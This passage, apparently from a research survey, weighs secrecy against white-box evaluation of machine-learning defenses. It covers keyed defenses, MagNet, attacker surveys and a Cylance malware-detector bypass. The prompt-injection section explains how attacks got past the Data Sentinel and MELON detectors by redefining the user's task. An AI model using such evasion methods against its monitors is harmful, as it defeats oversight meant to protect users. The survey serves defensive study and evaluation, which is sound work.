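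*ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) tested an ensemble of image classifiers. Each classifier received the picture after a different change, such as rotation or noise removal, and the ensemble combined their outputs. The ensemble for photographs in 100 categories had 22 members. In one experiment, the attacker knew 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the members. As this share grew, the attack succeeded more often without altering the pictures more, but it took more computing time.

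Another experiment measured how much time and alteration an attacker with full knowledge needed to fool the ensemble. The ensemble chose its answer by majority vote, and the attacker altered each picture to fool one member after another. Meng and colleagues measured the size of an alteration relative to the picture as ‖x − x′‖/‖x‖. With a limit of 0.05, the attack succeeded in 7.4 percent of cases. With a limit of 0.275, it succeeded in 71.8 percent, but it took about 34 seconds per picture, 170 times as long as an attack by someone unaware of the ensemble, and the alterations were large enough for a person to notice.

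The extra 34 seconds would matter to someone who needed millions of altered pictures but hardly at all to someone who needed one. The attack also used a simple method to fool each member, so a better method might have succeeded with smaller alterations. In a similar test on handwritten digits, a separate detector caught 89.8 percent of the altered pictures, but the attacker had not tried to evade it.

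### A finer scale of knowledge

These attackers do not fit neatly into two groups. The Model Armor attacker saw scores but did not know the design; the CAITLYN attacker knew the rules and got five yes-or-no answers; and the PDF attacker knew the algorithm and had similar data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, proposed that researchers state such differences precisely, and divided what an attacker may know into information about the model, data, training and defense.

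They represented each piece of information as an *oracle*, an imaginary device that supplies it on request. One oracle ranks above another if an attacker can use its answers to work out the other's. For example, an attacker with the model's parameters can calculate its scores for any picture, and an attacker with the scores can see which label scores highest. Someone who has only the labels cannot recover the scores directly. The ranking is partial because sometimes neither oracle's answers can be worked out from the other's. An attacker with the training data and another who can query the model each know something the other does not.

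The scale distinguishes attackers who know the defense's algorithm and parameters, those who know only the algorithm, and those who have a list of possible defenses. This is useful because Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm but doesn't settle whether they know the parameters. If testers reported a success rate at each level, readers could see how much protection depended on each secret.

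Fenaux and Kerschbaum found little evidence of this kind to collect. They gathered 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers, mostly from 2022 or later, and none of the attacks used information about a defense. Their comparison therefore mainly concerns models without defenses. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attacks had these success rates:

| What the attacker had | Attack success rate |
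|---|---|
| Training data, training method and a list of possible architectures | 72 to 93% |
| Labels returned by the model | 99% |
| Scores returned by the model | 98.5% |
| The model's parameters, in some cases with data | 96 to 100% |

The label-only attack did as well as attacks that used the parameters, so hiding an undefended model's parameters protects it very little if attackers can send enough queries. The table compares different attacks on different models, with different limits on how much the attacks could alter a picture, so small differences are not meaningful. One attack with even more data than the attacks in the first row succeeded only 19 percent of the time.

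The rates also include pictures that the models would have mislabeled anyway, about a quarter of them for the models with known error rates. Fenaux and Kerschbaum proposed a score that accounts for this, a² − b², where a is the share of altered pictures that a model mislabels and b is the share of originals that it mislabels. An attack that raises the error rate from 10 to 60 percent scores 0.35, while one that raises it from 50 to 60 percent scores 0.11.

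### The case for a weaker attacker

Perfect-knowledge evaluation can push designers toward defenses that make a model worse at its ordinary task. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argued in *PubDef* that this loss of performance is too great when most attackers will never have the model's parameters. Sitawarin and co-author David Wagner have also worked on attacks. Wagner helped break the ten detectors in 2017 and the ICLR defenses in 2018, and Sitawarin later ran the search attack for Nasr and colleagues.

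They proposed to use ordinary security measures first, such as keeping the parameters secret, returning only labels, limiting queries and watching for suspicious ones. The model itself would then have to resist only the attacks these measures cannot stop. The most important of these are transfer attacks from public models, which anyone can download. They assume an attacker who can use every public model for the same task but cannot train a new one or send many queries to the target.

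PubDef trains a classifier on pictures altered to fool a few public models. The researchers used four models for CIFAR-10 and three each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They tested the classifier with 11 attack methods on 24 public models, most of which were not used in training, and reported the combination of method and model that worked best for the attacker.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, no defense | Ordinary accuracy, adversarial training | Ordinary accuracy, PubDef | Under transfer attack, adversarial training | Under transfer attack, PubDef |
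|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

Every classifier without a defense scored zero under transfer attack. PubDef did better than adversarial training both with and without an attack. On ImageNet, it lost less than 2 points of ordinary accuracy, while adversarial training lost more than 17.

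Sitawarin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the defender's strategy and would choose the best attack against it, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, so this is not security through obscurity in the usual sense. They withheld the parameters and the training data, and limited the number of queries.

They also tested whether choosing at random among several models would help. They trained four classifiers, each to resist attacks from one public model. With the best random mixture, the defender could expect 73 percent accuracy against an attacker who also played optimally. A single classifier trained against all four kinds of attack was between 90.4 and 96.3 percent accurate against each of them, so in this case better training helped more than a secret choice of model.

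PubDef's threat model excludes white-box attackers, who would probably do much better because PubDef is trained on pictures altered to fool other models. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, its training doesn't include a search for alterations that fool the classifier itself.

PubDef could still be the better choice if such attacks were rare. Suppose that white-box attacks always beat it, and that all other ImageNet pictures are unaltered. The classifier with adversarial training would get at most 36.2 percent of the attacked pictures right, since a white-box attacker can also use transfer attacks. White-box attacks would then have to make up at least 30 percent of all pictures before adversarial training gave better overall accuracy:

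78.6(1 − a) = 63.0(1 − a) + 36.2a, so a ≈ 0.30.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for a face-recognition lock, where a single successful attack may let in a thief, though it is reasonable for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

The limits on the attacker's training and queries also have to hold. Sitawarin and colleagues thought their assumptions suited malware detection and authentication, where a failed attack may expose the attacker immediately. But the PDF attacker of 2014 needed only 100 similar files to train a substitute model, so the assumption that attackers cannot train a model is doubtful for some detectors. Label-only attacks have succeeded on ImageNet, which suggests that a service with weak query limits should not rely on the other restrictions for protection.

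### How long the secret lasts

A secret is worth more if it greatly reduces the attacker's success rate and if most attacks happen before anyone discovers it. Let u be the success rate of uninformed attackers, v the rate of informed attackers, and s the share of attacks that come before the secret is out. The average success rate is

su + (1 − s)v = v − s(v − u).

On Llama-3.3-70B, Nasr and colleagues measured an attack success rate against MELON of 76 percent when attackers didn't know how it works and 95 percent when they did. Suppose a company uses MELON for 12 months, attacks arrive evenly through the year, and attackers learn how it works after 3 months. The average success rate is then 0.25 × 76 + 0.75 × 95 = 90.25 percent. Three months of secrecy lower the average by less than 5 points, and each additional month lowers it by about 1.6.

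The next table compares this with two hypothetical defenses that informed attackers also beat 95 percent of the time. Uninformed attackers beat one of them 90 percent of the time and the other only 5 percent.

| Secret lasts | u = 90% | u = 76% (MELON) | u = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 months | 93.75% | 90.25% | 72.5% |
| 6 months | 92.5% | 85.5% | 50% |
| 9 months | 91.25% | 80.75% | 27.5% |
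| 12 months | 90% | 76% | 5% |

The date of a leak matters a great deal when knowing the defense makes an attack much more successful, because the success rate could jump from 5 to 95 percent once the defense leaks. If that gap is small, the date hardly matters, because the defense is poor even while it is secret.

A company can't predict when a secret will leak, but it can work with probabilities. If the secret has a 10 percent chance of leaking at the start of each month, it will stay secret for about 6.5 of the 12 months on average. The expected success rate is then about 85 percent for MELON and 47 percent for the defense with the large gap.

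These averages assume that attacks come at the same rate before and after the leak. If attackers rush to exploit a leaked weakness, secrecy helps less. Suppose there are 10 attacks a month for the first 3 months and 50 a month afterward. Only 30 of the year's 480 attacks then face the secret version of MELON, and the average success rate is 93.8 percent. An attacker who can wait for the leak has a 95 percent chance of success, whatever the average is.

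Changing the defense regularly can make secrecy last longer. If a company replaces its detection rules every four weeks and attackers need three weeks to work out each new set, the rules are secret three-quarters of the time. For the defense with the large gap, this would hold the average success rate to 27.5 percent, if each new set was as good as the last and the company could keep producing them.

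## Can a machine-learning defense have a key?

Replacing a cipher's key takes only a moment, but a company that changes its detection rules every few weeks has to invent part of its defense each time. Kerckhoffs's principle lets the defender keep only the key secret, so if a machine-learning defense has a key, testers who follow the principle may withhold it from the attacker.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues set two tests for such a secret. The defender must be able to generate a new one efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about the secret. Their example of a defense that fails the second test adds the same secret numbers to a classifier's scores for every picture. Suppose the classifier gives a picture the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the system returns 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. An attacker who knows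 the original scores can subtract them to find the secret numbers (0.2, −0.1 and 0.3), then remove those numbers from every later answer. The defender could replace the numbers instantly, but the attacker could find the new ones with one more query.

### The model's weights

A trained model's parameters, or weights, are the most obvious candidate for a key, since a company can publish the model's design and training method while keeping the weights on its own servers. If the weights are the key, Kerckhoffs's principle does not by itself require white-box testing.

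Nobody rejects a cipher because a thief with the key can read the messages, so it can seem unfair to reject a classifier because it fails against someone who has its weights. Some designers of defenses have argued along these lines. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) proposed defending against a *gray-box* attacker, who knows everything about a defense except its parameters. It considered a white-box attacker, who knows those too, very difficult to stop, because any classifier that falls short of human judgment makes mistakes that such an attacker can look for. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran et al.) made the comparison with ciphers more directly, observing that every secure algorithm contains some secret. It concluded that defenses against white-box attacks would rarely find practical use.

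This is a reasonable reading of Kerckhoffs, since his article does not settle what would count as a key in a machine that learns. Anyone who cites him in support of white-box testing has to show that the weights are unsuitable as a key.

One argument against using a model's weights as its key is that replacing them requires new training, which is expensive for a large model. New weights also may not shut out someone who has stolen the old ones, whereas a stolen cipher key is useless for reading messages encrypted with a new one. A paper in *Proceedings ICAI 2025* (2025) supports a "keyed box" threat model, in which some parts of the system are hidden from the attacker, who then cannot be sure of reproducing the defender's classifier. But the same paper notes that when different models misclassify an altered picture, they often agree on the wrong label. A thief could therefore develop attacks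 on the stolen model and try them on its replacement.

Weights also influence every answer the model gives. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) points out that attackers can probe a classifier through the same access ordinary users have, which makes probing hard to prevent. The attacker does not need the exact weights, because queries can reveal enough about the gradient to guide an attack, and a stand-in model trained on the answers may work as well as the original. Researchers have even extracted some parameters of commercial language models.

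Keeping the weights secret still offers some protection. Extracting a small part of a large model falls far short of copying it, and Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models failed against GPT-5. Carlini and colleagues' second test is strict, since a secret fails it if queries reveal anything about it. A company may reasonably count on hidden weights to slow attackers down, but it cannot rely on them as a cipher user relies on a key, and a developer who publishes the weights has no such secret.

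### Keyed intrusion detectors

Other designers have added a separate secret that is much smaller than the weights. The intrusion detector that Mrdovic and Perunicic built in 2008 splits web traffic into "words" at a set of separator characters, such as spaces and slashes, and stores all the words found in normal traffic. It then scores each new packet by the percentage of its words that are not among the stored ones. While looking for the best set of separators, they realized that the detector did not need sensible ones. Each site could choose its own at random and keep them secret, and an attacker would not know which words counted as normal.

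In a trial with 20 random separators, every packet in 15 test attacks scored at least 55 percent, while most normal packets scored below 10 percent, much as they had with the ordinary separators. The separators came from a range of 119 characters, which allows about 2.5 × 10²² different sets of 20. A site that has kept its training traffic can change the key fairly easily by dividing that traffic into words again with new separators.

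KIDS, a later detector presented in 2010, also made both its model of normal traffic and its scores depend on a key. Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, showed that an attacker who could send requests and get feedback on them could recover the key with a small number of queries. They called recovering the key "extremely simple" and demonstrated it for two kinds of attacker.

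A large number of possible keys is little help if an attacker can find the key one piece at a time. If an attacker could learn from a single query whether a particular character was a separator, 119 queries would reveal the whole set, however many possible sets there were. Cipher designers take care to prevent this, so someone who has guessed most of a good cipher's key correctly should get no sign of being close.

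Losing a key can also leave a defender worse off than having no key at all. The detector Anagram models normal traffic as short sequences of bytes, and in one version a secret mask determined how it processed each packet. According to *Randomized anagram revisited*, an attacker who could send chosen inputs for a short time could recover the mask, and anyone who knew it could evade the detector more easily than if there had been no mask.

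A secret that has no effect on the system's answers cannot leak through them. Sethi and colleagues proposed keeping a secret of nearly this kind. They would deploy a simple classifier that uses only some of the useful features, so that an attacker who learns to evade it still does not know everything that distinguishes legitimate data. The simple classifier is easier to evade, but attacks on it stand out more from ordinary use, which helps the defender notice them and retrain. The secret therefore helps the defender recover from an attack but does little to prevent one.

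### Scrambled pictures

Taran and colleagues explicitly based their classifier on Kerckhoffs's second requirement. Before a picture reaches the classifier, a separate component rearranges its pixels in a secret order, which is the key. The component uses the same order for every picture, including those used to train the classifier. If P(x, k) is the picture x rearranged with key k, and f is the classifier, the system's output is f(P(x, k)). The attacker has neither k nor the rearranged pictures.

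A person could not recognize a scrambled picture, but a neural network can learn to, because each pixel always moves to the same place. The tests used the first 1,000 test pictures from each of two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small pictures of clothing. Three versions of an attack by Carlini and Wagner made ordinary classifiers wrong on nearly all the pictures. Classifiers that used the secret pixel order were wrong on 9 to 15 percent of the digits and 12 to 13 percent of the clothing. A simpler attack raised the error rate of ordinary classifiers to 92 percent for digits and 61 percent for clothing, compared with 18 and 27.5 percent for classifiers with the key. On unaltered pictures, scrambling added at most 2 percentage points to the error rate for digits and 4 points for clothing.

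Each picture has 784 pixels, which can be arranged in 784! ways. That number has more than 1,900 digits, so an attacker could not try every order. But the attacker only needs a picture that the system will mislabel, and may be able to find one without knowing the secret order. Attacks that rely only on the system's answers search for such a picture. The researchers' threat model allowed the attacker to see those answers, but they tested only gradient-based attacks and left the others for future work.

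The key is also less convenient than a cipher's, because the classifier learns from pictures scrambled in one particular order and must be retrained for a new one. Taran and colleagues wanted every self-driving car, for example, to have its own key and classifier, and acknowledged that this would make training more complex. They also assumed that the scrambling would happen on a protected server or chip, because an attacker who saw its output could easily work out the key.

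Later designers kept the idea and tested it more rigorously. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) describes a method that divides a picture into blocks and rearranges the pixels in every block in the same secret order. Sharing one order across blocks leaves far fewer keys. A block of n pixels has n! orders, so 16 pixels give about 21 trillion keys, or 44 bits. The designers tested the defense against an attacker who guesses a key at random, scrambles a picture with it, runs an ordinary gradient-based attack and then restores the original order.

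*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) added two stronger tests. In one, the attacker combined the gradients from 30 guessed keys to look for an alteration that would work with any key. In the other, the attacker trained a substitute model with the attacker's own key. The designers reported that the defense remained robust in all these tests. However, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), which proposed a new keyed defense, acknowledged that carefully designed adaptive attacks could bypass the previous one. The new defense uses several secret keys and can choose among them at random for each picture. Its good results, like the earlier ones, come from its designers' own tests.

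### Drawing a new secret every time

Randomness generated afresh for each input passes both of Carlini and colleagues' tests, because the defender replaces it constantly and an attacker who learned one draw could not use it to predict the next. Carlini and colleagues accept it as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, provided that the attacker knows the distribution from which the defense draws. But keeping the draw secret helps only against attacks that depend on it, and an attacker may find one that works whatever the draw.

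The defense MagNet uses autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input. Meng and Chen trained them only on ordinary pictures, so they reproduce those well and unusual ones badly. MagNet rejects a picture if the autoencoder's copy differs too much from the original. Otherwise it gives the classifier the copy, which should no longer contain an attacker's small alterations.

Meng and Chen drew their inspiration from cryptography. They wrote that a good cipher is secure because it has many possible keys and no attack is better than trying them all. In the same spirit, they proposed training many autoencoders and choosing one at random for each session or even each picture. To make the autoencoders differ, they subtracted a measure of their diversity from the error that training tries to minimize:

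Σ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σ MSE(aeᵢ(x), m).

Here aeᵢ(x) is the copy that autoencoder i makes of picture x, m is the average of all the copies, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two pictures. A larger α makes the copies more different from one another but less accurate.

In one experiment, the attacker and the defender each used one of eight autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10. When the attacker designed the altered pictures for the autoencoder the defender used, accuracy was mostly zero. When the two autoencoders were different, accuracy was above 90 percent. When both sides chose at random, it was above 80 percent, about what one would expect if the attacker guesses right one time in eight.

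In this test, Meng and Chen did not try to fool all the autoencoders at once, although they had stated that the defense would work only if an attacker could not feasibly do so. The existing attack program could handle only one network, so they removed the part of MagNet that rejects pictures and attacked one autoencoder at a time.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet under the gray-box threat model. They trained 32 autoencoders, separate from the defender's 16, and searched for alterations that fooled the classifier and escaped rejection with all 32. The altered images also worked against the defender's autoencoders, which the attackers had never seen. The attack made the classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance 99 percent of the time on handwritten digits and every time on CIFAR-10. On average,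 the alterations were larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier, by 37 percent on digits and by 50 percent on CIFAR-10, where the alterations needed had been very small.

The attackers did not need to know any autoencoder's parameters or which one MagNet would choose. The parameters were secret and the defender selected among the autoencoders at random, but anyone with similar data could train autoencoders with the same weaknesses. This is also the best experimental evidence against the argument that weights can serve as a key.

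An attacker may not even need to know that MagNet is there. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool an unprotected classifier, but measured the alteration differently, by adding up the changes to all the pixels. Many of these pictures got past MagNet on both datasets. This result weakened even Meng and Chen's easier claim, that accuracy was high against attackers who were unaware of the defense.

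*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found a similar problem with defenses that disturb each picture slightly before classifying it, for example by adding random noise. The attacker assumed one type of disturbance and designed altered pictures to survive it, and these pictures often defeated defenses that used another type. Pictures designed for noise drawn from a Laplace distribution transferred best, lowering the accuracy of every defense in the comparison by at least 44.3 percent. An attacker could therefore succeed without knowing the random values drawn, even after assuming the wrong distribution.

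### A secret word inside a prompt

Data Sentinel raises an alarm when a second language model fails to repeat a secret string. This string looks more like a traditional key. A random string of seven capital letters has about 8 billion possibilities, and the defender can generate a new one with very little effort.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who does not know the secret string but knows nearly everything else, including the parameters of both models and the wording around the string. It justifies withholding the string on the grounds that cryptographers also withhold keys. This follows Kerckhoffs more closely than a gray-box threat model does, since the weights are public and the secret is small and easy to replace.

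An ordinary language model sometimes fails to repeat the string when the text is harmless, or repeats it despite an attack. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the second model to be more vulnerable to prompt injection, so that it would reliably follow hidden instructions and thereby reveal them. They alternated between improving the attacks and improving the detector. Data Sentinel then missed at most 7 percent of injections from nine existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms. The version without this training missed up to 21 percent of injections in one group of attacks and raised false alarms on up to 10 percent of harmless texts for some tasks. They also reported good results against three adaptive attacks, except when the attacker wanted the system to perform its usual task but get the wrong answer.

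Nasr and colleagues' attack, which got past Data Sentinel in every case, used two tasks from that evaluation: judging whether a text is positive or negative, and judging whether it is spam. The attacker had to make the system perform one task when the user had asked for the other, without setting off the alarm. The system performed the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy in both directions, about as well as a system with no defense. The attack text redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it, and the attacker did not have to learn the secret string.

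*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) explains why keeping the string secret is not enough. The second model reads the secret instruction and the untrusted text in a single prompt, so the attacker's text can affect what the model does with the secret even though the attacker never sees it. The paper's attack used this to make the model give the expected answer. It reduced the detection rate to as low as 1.5 percent and achieved the attacker's goal up to 88 percent of the time, without automated search or access to the model's parameters.

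The special training made this easier, because a model that readily follows hidden instructions will also follow one that helps the attacker avoid detection. An army would have the same problem if its cipher clerk, who has to know the key, carried out any orders he found in the messages. The enemy could get him to use the key for them without learning what it was.

MELON's hidden second run has a similar weakness, and attackers got past it even when they did not know it existed. These are only two designs, and a detector that kept its secret separate from the untrusted text might do better. Data Sentinel cannot simply separate them, however, because it works by letting the untrusted text interfere with the secret instruction.

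### What a cipher's key adds

The two tests cover whether an attacker can learn the secret and whether the defender can replace it, but not how well the attacker can do without it. As in the coin-flip game, that depends on the share of possible keys that a single attack beats, not on the number of keys. Carlini and Wagner's pictures for attacking MagNet worked against nearly every choice the defender could make, so adding more autoencoders of the same kind would hardly have helped.

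Cryptographers believe that no feasible attack on a good cipher does much better than guessing the key. Mrdovic and Perunicic gave the example of DES, the US encryption standard from 1977 to 2002. In their account, nobody found a practical way around its key, and the government replaced it mainly because computers had become fast enough to try all the keys. A longer key solved that problem, but it would not have protected MagNet or Data Sentinel, because the attackers were not searching for the key.

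For the ciphers in everyday use, this confidence comes mostly from years of failed attacks, not from a proof. Keyed machine-learning defenses have no comparable record, and they may have trouble building one because a classifier has to recognize a cat whatever the key. Its keyed versions must therefore behave alike on ordinary pictures, and they may well make many of the same mistakes on altered ones.

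Testers can still evaluate a defense without giving the attacker its key. Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers who claim gray-box security let the attacker train a copy of the defense and develop attacks on the copy, instead of only trying attacks developed on an unprotected model. The same approach works for defenses that scramble pictures or use secret strings. The attacker develops the attack with other keys, and the testers then measure how often it succeeds against keys that weren't used to develop it. A second test in which the attacker has the real key would show how much a leak would weaken the defense.

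## Observation of deployed systems: what attackers know and do

Whether testers should give an attacker the details of a defense depends partly on whether real attackers could get them. Many researchers and security engineers consider perfect-knowledge evaluation needlessly pessimistic because they believe most attackers will never learn these details. Surveys and records of real attacks provide some support for this belief, but outsiders have worked out the secrets of several commercial systems, in one case within a week.

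### Games without a real opponent

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defending image classifiers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any particular security problem. In the usual game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it only slightly. They counted more than fifty papers that used these rules but couldn't find a real product whose attackers would have to obey them.

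Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get it past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. The author of a malicious program can rewrite any part of it as long as it still does its damage.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the best available classifier of handwritten digits, which had survived many attempts to break it within the usual limits. When they changed the background freely but left the digit legible, the classifier failed every time. A cruder attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It used no knowledge of the classifier and needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

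Much of this criticism concerns what the attacker is allowed to do, and it implies that the usual tests are too easy. But Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that attackers know as much as testers assume. For example, a social media site might ban someone the first time they try to upload a pornographic picture, and its users can report pictures that the filter misses. Gilmer and colleagues thought it might be unrealistic to assume that such an attacker has full knowledge of the filter and its training data.

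One concern was that researchers would neglect simpler attacks. Many defenses make a classifier worse at labeling ordinary pictures, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until one gets through. For example, if a defense raises the error rate on ordinary pictures from 2 to 5 percent, an attacker with 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, up from 33 percent.

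In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduced, a defended classifier was better than an undefended one only if an attacker was present at least 7.1 percent of the time. But the attack in that comparison ran for only ten steps, and a stronger one might have made the defended classifier look less useful and raised the threshold. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged this kind of problem, noting that researchers had already broken 18 defenses that had passed their designers' tests.

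### What attackers did to a phishing detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence in company records, including those of some of their own employers. One of their studies concerned phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company used several image classifiers to recognize these pages and sent doubtful cases to human analysts.

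In July 2022 the system examined hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 of the 100, blurred the logo in 23, cropped images in 20 and left out the company's name in 16. Some pages combined several of these tricks, which phishers had used against text-recognition software for decades.

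None of the tricks required a gradient or any knowledge of the classifiers' parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't prove how anyone had made a particular page, but thought it sensible to conclude that attackers would prefer such easy methods.

The study is good evidence that crude attacks are common, but weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. If an attacker had made the system confidently accept a phishing page, the page would not have gone to the analysts, and the researchers would not have seen it.

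It also describes how attackers behaved against the defenses of 2022. A criminal who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to study the detector further. If the company fixed that weakness, some criminals would give up and others would try harder, but the records can't show how many would do each.

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Of its more than 1,600 reports, two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". But successful evasions often go unnoticed, and a company that notices one may not report it.

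### Facebook's layers

Facebook's system, as Apruzzese and colleagues described it, has several layers of defense against spammers. It first tries to block automated activity, which stops many attackers from sending rapid queries. It then checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a spammer's. The last layer contains the classifiers that examine the content, which researchers usually attack. This makes the system much harder to study than research papers often assume, where a spammer can send a classifier as many pictures as necessary and see its decision on each.

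When Facebook blocks an attacker, the attacker usually can't tell which layer of its defenses was responsible. The system may ban the account, delete the post, ask the user to solve a puzzle, or wait, and its response to the same post can vary. An attacker who had the content classifier's parameters would still have to get through the other layers.

These layers work well against spammers because each post earns very little, so a spammer has to send far more posts than most ordinary users do. A spammer who carefully imitated an ordinary user would be harder to catch, but Apruzzese and colleagues expected few to find this worth the effort and considered it acceptable for the layer that checks behavior to miss them. This reasoning would not reassure a company whose attacker needs to succeed only once.

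The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, made a similar economic argument in a 2022 Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduced. He asked why Sophos should prioritize adversarial examples when its detectors already missed many attacks that were more common. He also bet that if someone used the published attacks widely, Sophos would block them within a few hours. A researcher replied that the attacks were still useful for showing that a model had not learned what its designers expected.

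Later work repeats the objection. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, observes that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on Internet forums much more widely than ones found with gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders have neither the gradients nor a way to query the detector. It also argues that most defenses against these attacks bring too little benefit to justify the resources they need.

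An attacker may be able to run much the same attack without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may not compute gradients, and it models such an attacker as running a similar search with randomly chosen candidate changes. Under this model, gradients would mainly save the attacker time.

### Contests with uninformed attackers

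Apruzzese and colleagues also studied two contests in which the attackers knew very little about the systems. In 2021, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code without changing how the pages looked. They could submit pages to seven detectors as often as they liked, and each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing.

Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The contest rewarded teams that used few queries. The winners, two security researchers, used 320, or fewer than five for each combination of page and detector. The third-place contestant, who worked alone, used 608 queries but finished on the twelfth day, a month before the winners. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably with a program that required little human work. The number of queries was therefore a poor measure of the attackers' effort.

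In a 2020 contest, participants first built malware detectors and then tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The winning detector combined several methods, including one designed to deal with attackers who query the system repeatedly, and stopped 77 percent of the programs that contestants submitted. The winners of the attack round still got all 50 programs past every detector, using a simple and well-known way of disguising malware.

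The contestants succeeded without the detectors' parameters or gradients, but they were experts who could adjust their attacks to the detectors' outputs. A test against a fixed list of old attacks would have missed what they did. The contests made attacking easier by allowing unlimited submissions, and the phishing detectors also gave precise scores, so the results are weak evidence of how the same people would have done against Facebook.

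### What companies let outsiders see

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked people who build AI systems how much access outsiders have. Between April and July 2023, 271 people answered an anonymous 43-question questionnaire. About half had models in production. The researchers left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT.

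| Access for outsiders | Available | Not available |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Sending inputs to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing the model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

(The remaining respondents did not answer or gave access only to some people, such as employees and customers.)

Only 4.1 percent of respondents reported the combination of access that a white-box attack on a finished model usually requires, while 34.6 percent reported the conditions for a black-box attack. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is realistic, although every type of attack in the study was possible against some of the systems.

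Respondents also reported how many queries an outsider could send:

| Queries allowed | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues compared eleven black-box attacks with these figures, and eight of them needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few companies set a limit in that range, but about 24 percent of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries, enough for any of the eight. Only two of the eleven attacks could work with fewer than 100.

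The survey shows what access practitioners believe they allow, and some of them may be wrong. Someone whose company puts a model inside a phone app might answer that outsiders cannot get it, although a determined user could extract it. A 2021 study that Apruzzese and colleagues cite found that 41 percent of apps with machine-learning models did nothing to protect the models. Grosse and colleagues warn that their survey covers only the kinds of access practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be greater.

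Of the respondents, 48.1 percent took a model from someone else and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can develop attacks on it and try them on the company's version. These attacks will not always work, but the attacker knows more than the company's answer about access suggests.

Respondents who knew more about AI security did not allow noticeably less access than others. Grosse and colleagues suggested that business models or the type of application might explain the differences in access. A company may therefore set a strict query limit for reasons unrelated to security and remove it when customers complain.

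Apruzzese and colleagues describe two earlier surveys about priorities. In a 2020 study of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on their models. In a 2022 study, participants usually responded to proposed countermeasures by asking why anyone would bother. These answers explain why companies rarely test their models against informed attackers. They don't show that the models are safe, since a company that never looks for such attacks is unlikely to find any.

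### A malware detector analyzed in a week

Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. The network and the thousands of file properties it took as input were secret, and Cylance encrypted the file that contained the network. But the software had to decrypt that file to use it, so every customer's computer also held the key.

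In 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, reverse-engineered the software. They say in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) that they were not AI experts. They learned about the design partly from patents and public talks. The software logged the score it gave each file, and they found a way to run the scoring component separately, so they could test as many files as they wanted.

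They found that the network gave too much weight to certain text from legitimate software. Adding such text to a malicious program could make it look harmless without changing what the program did. On Cylance's scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (safest), the score of one well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to 999.

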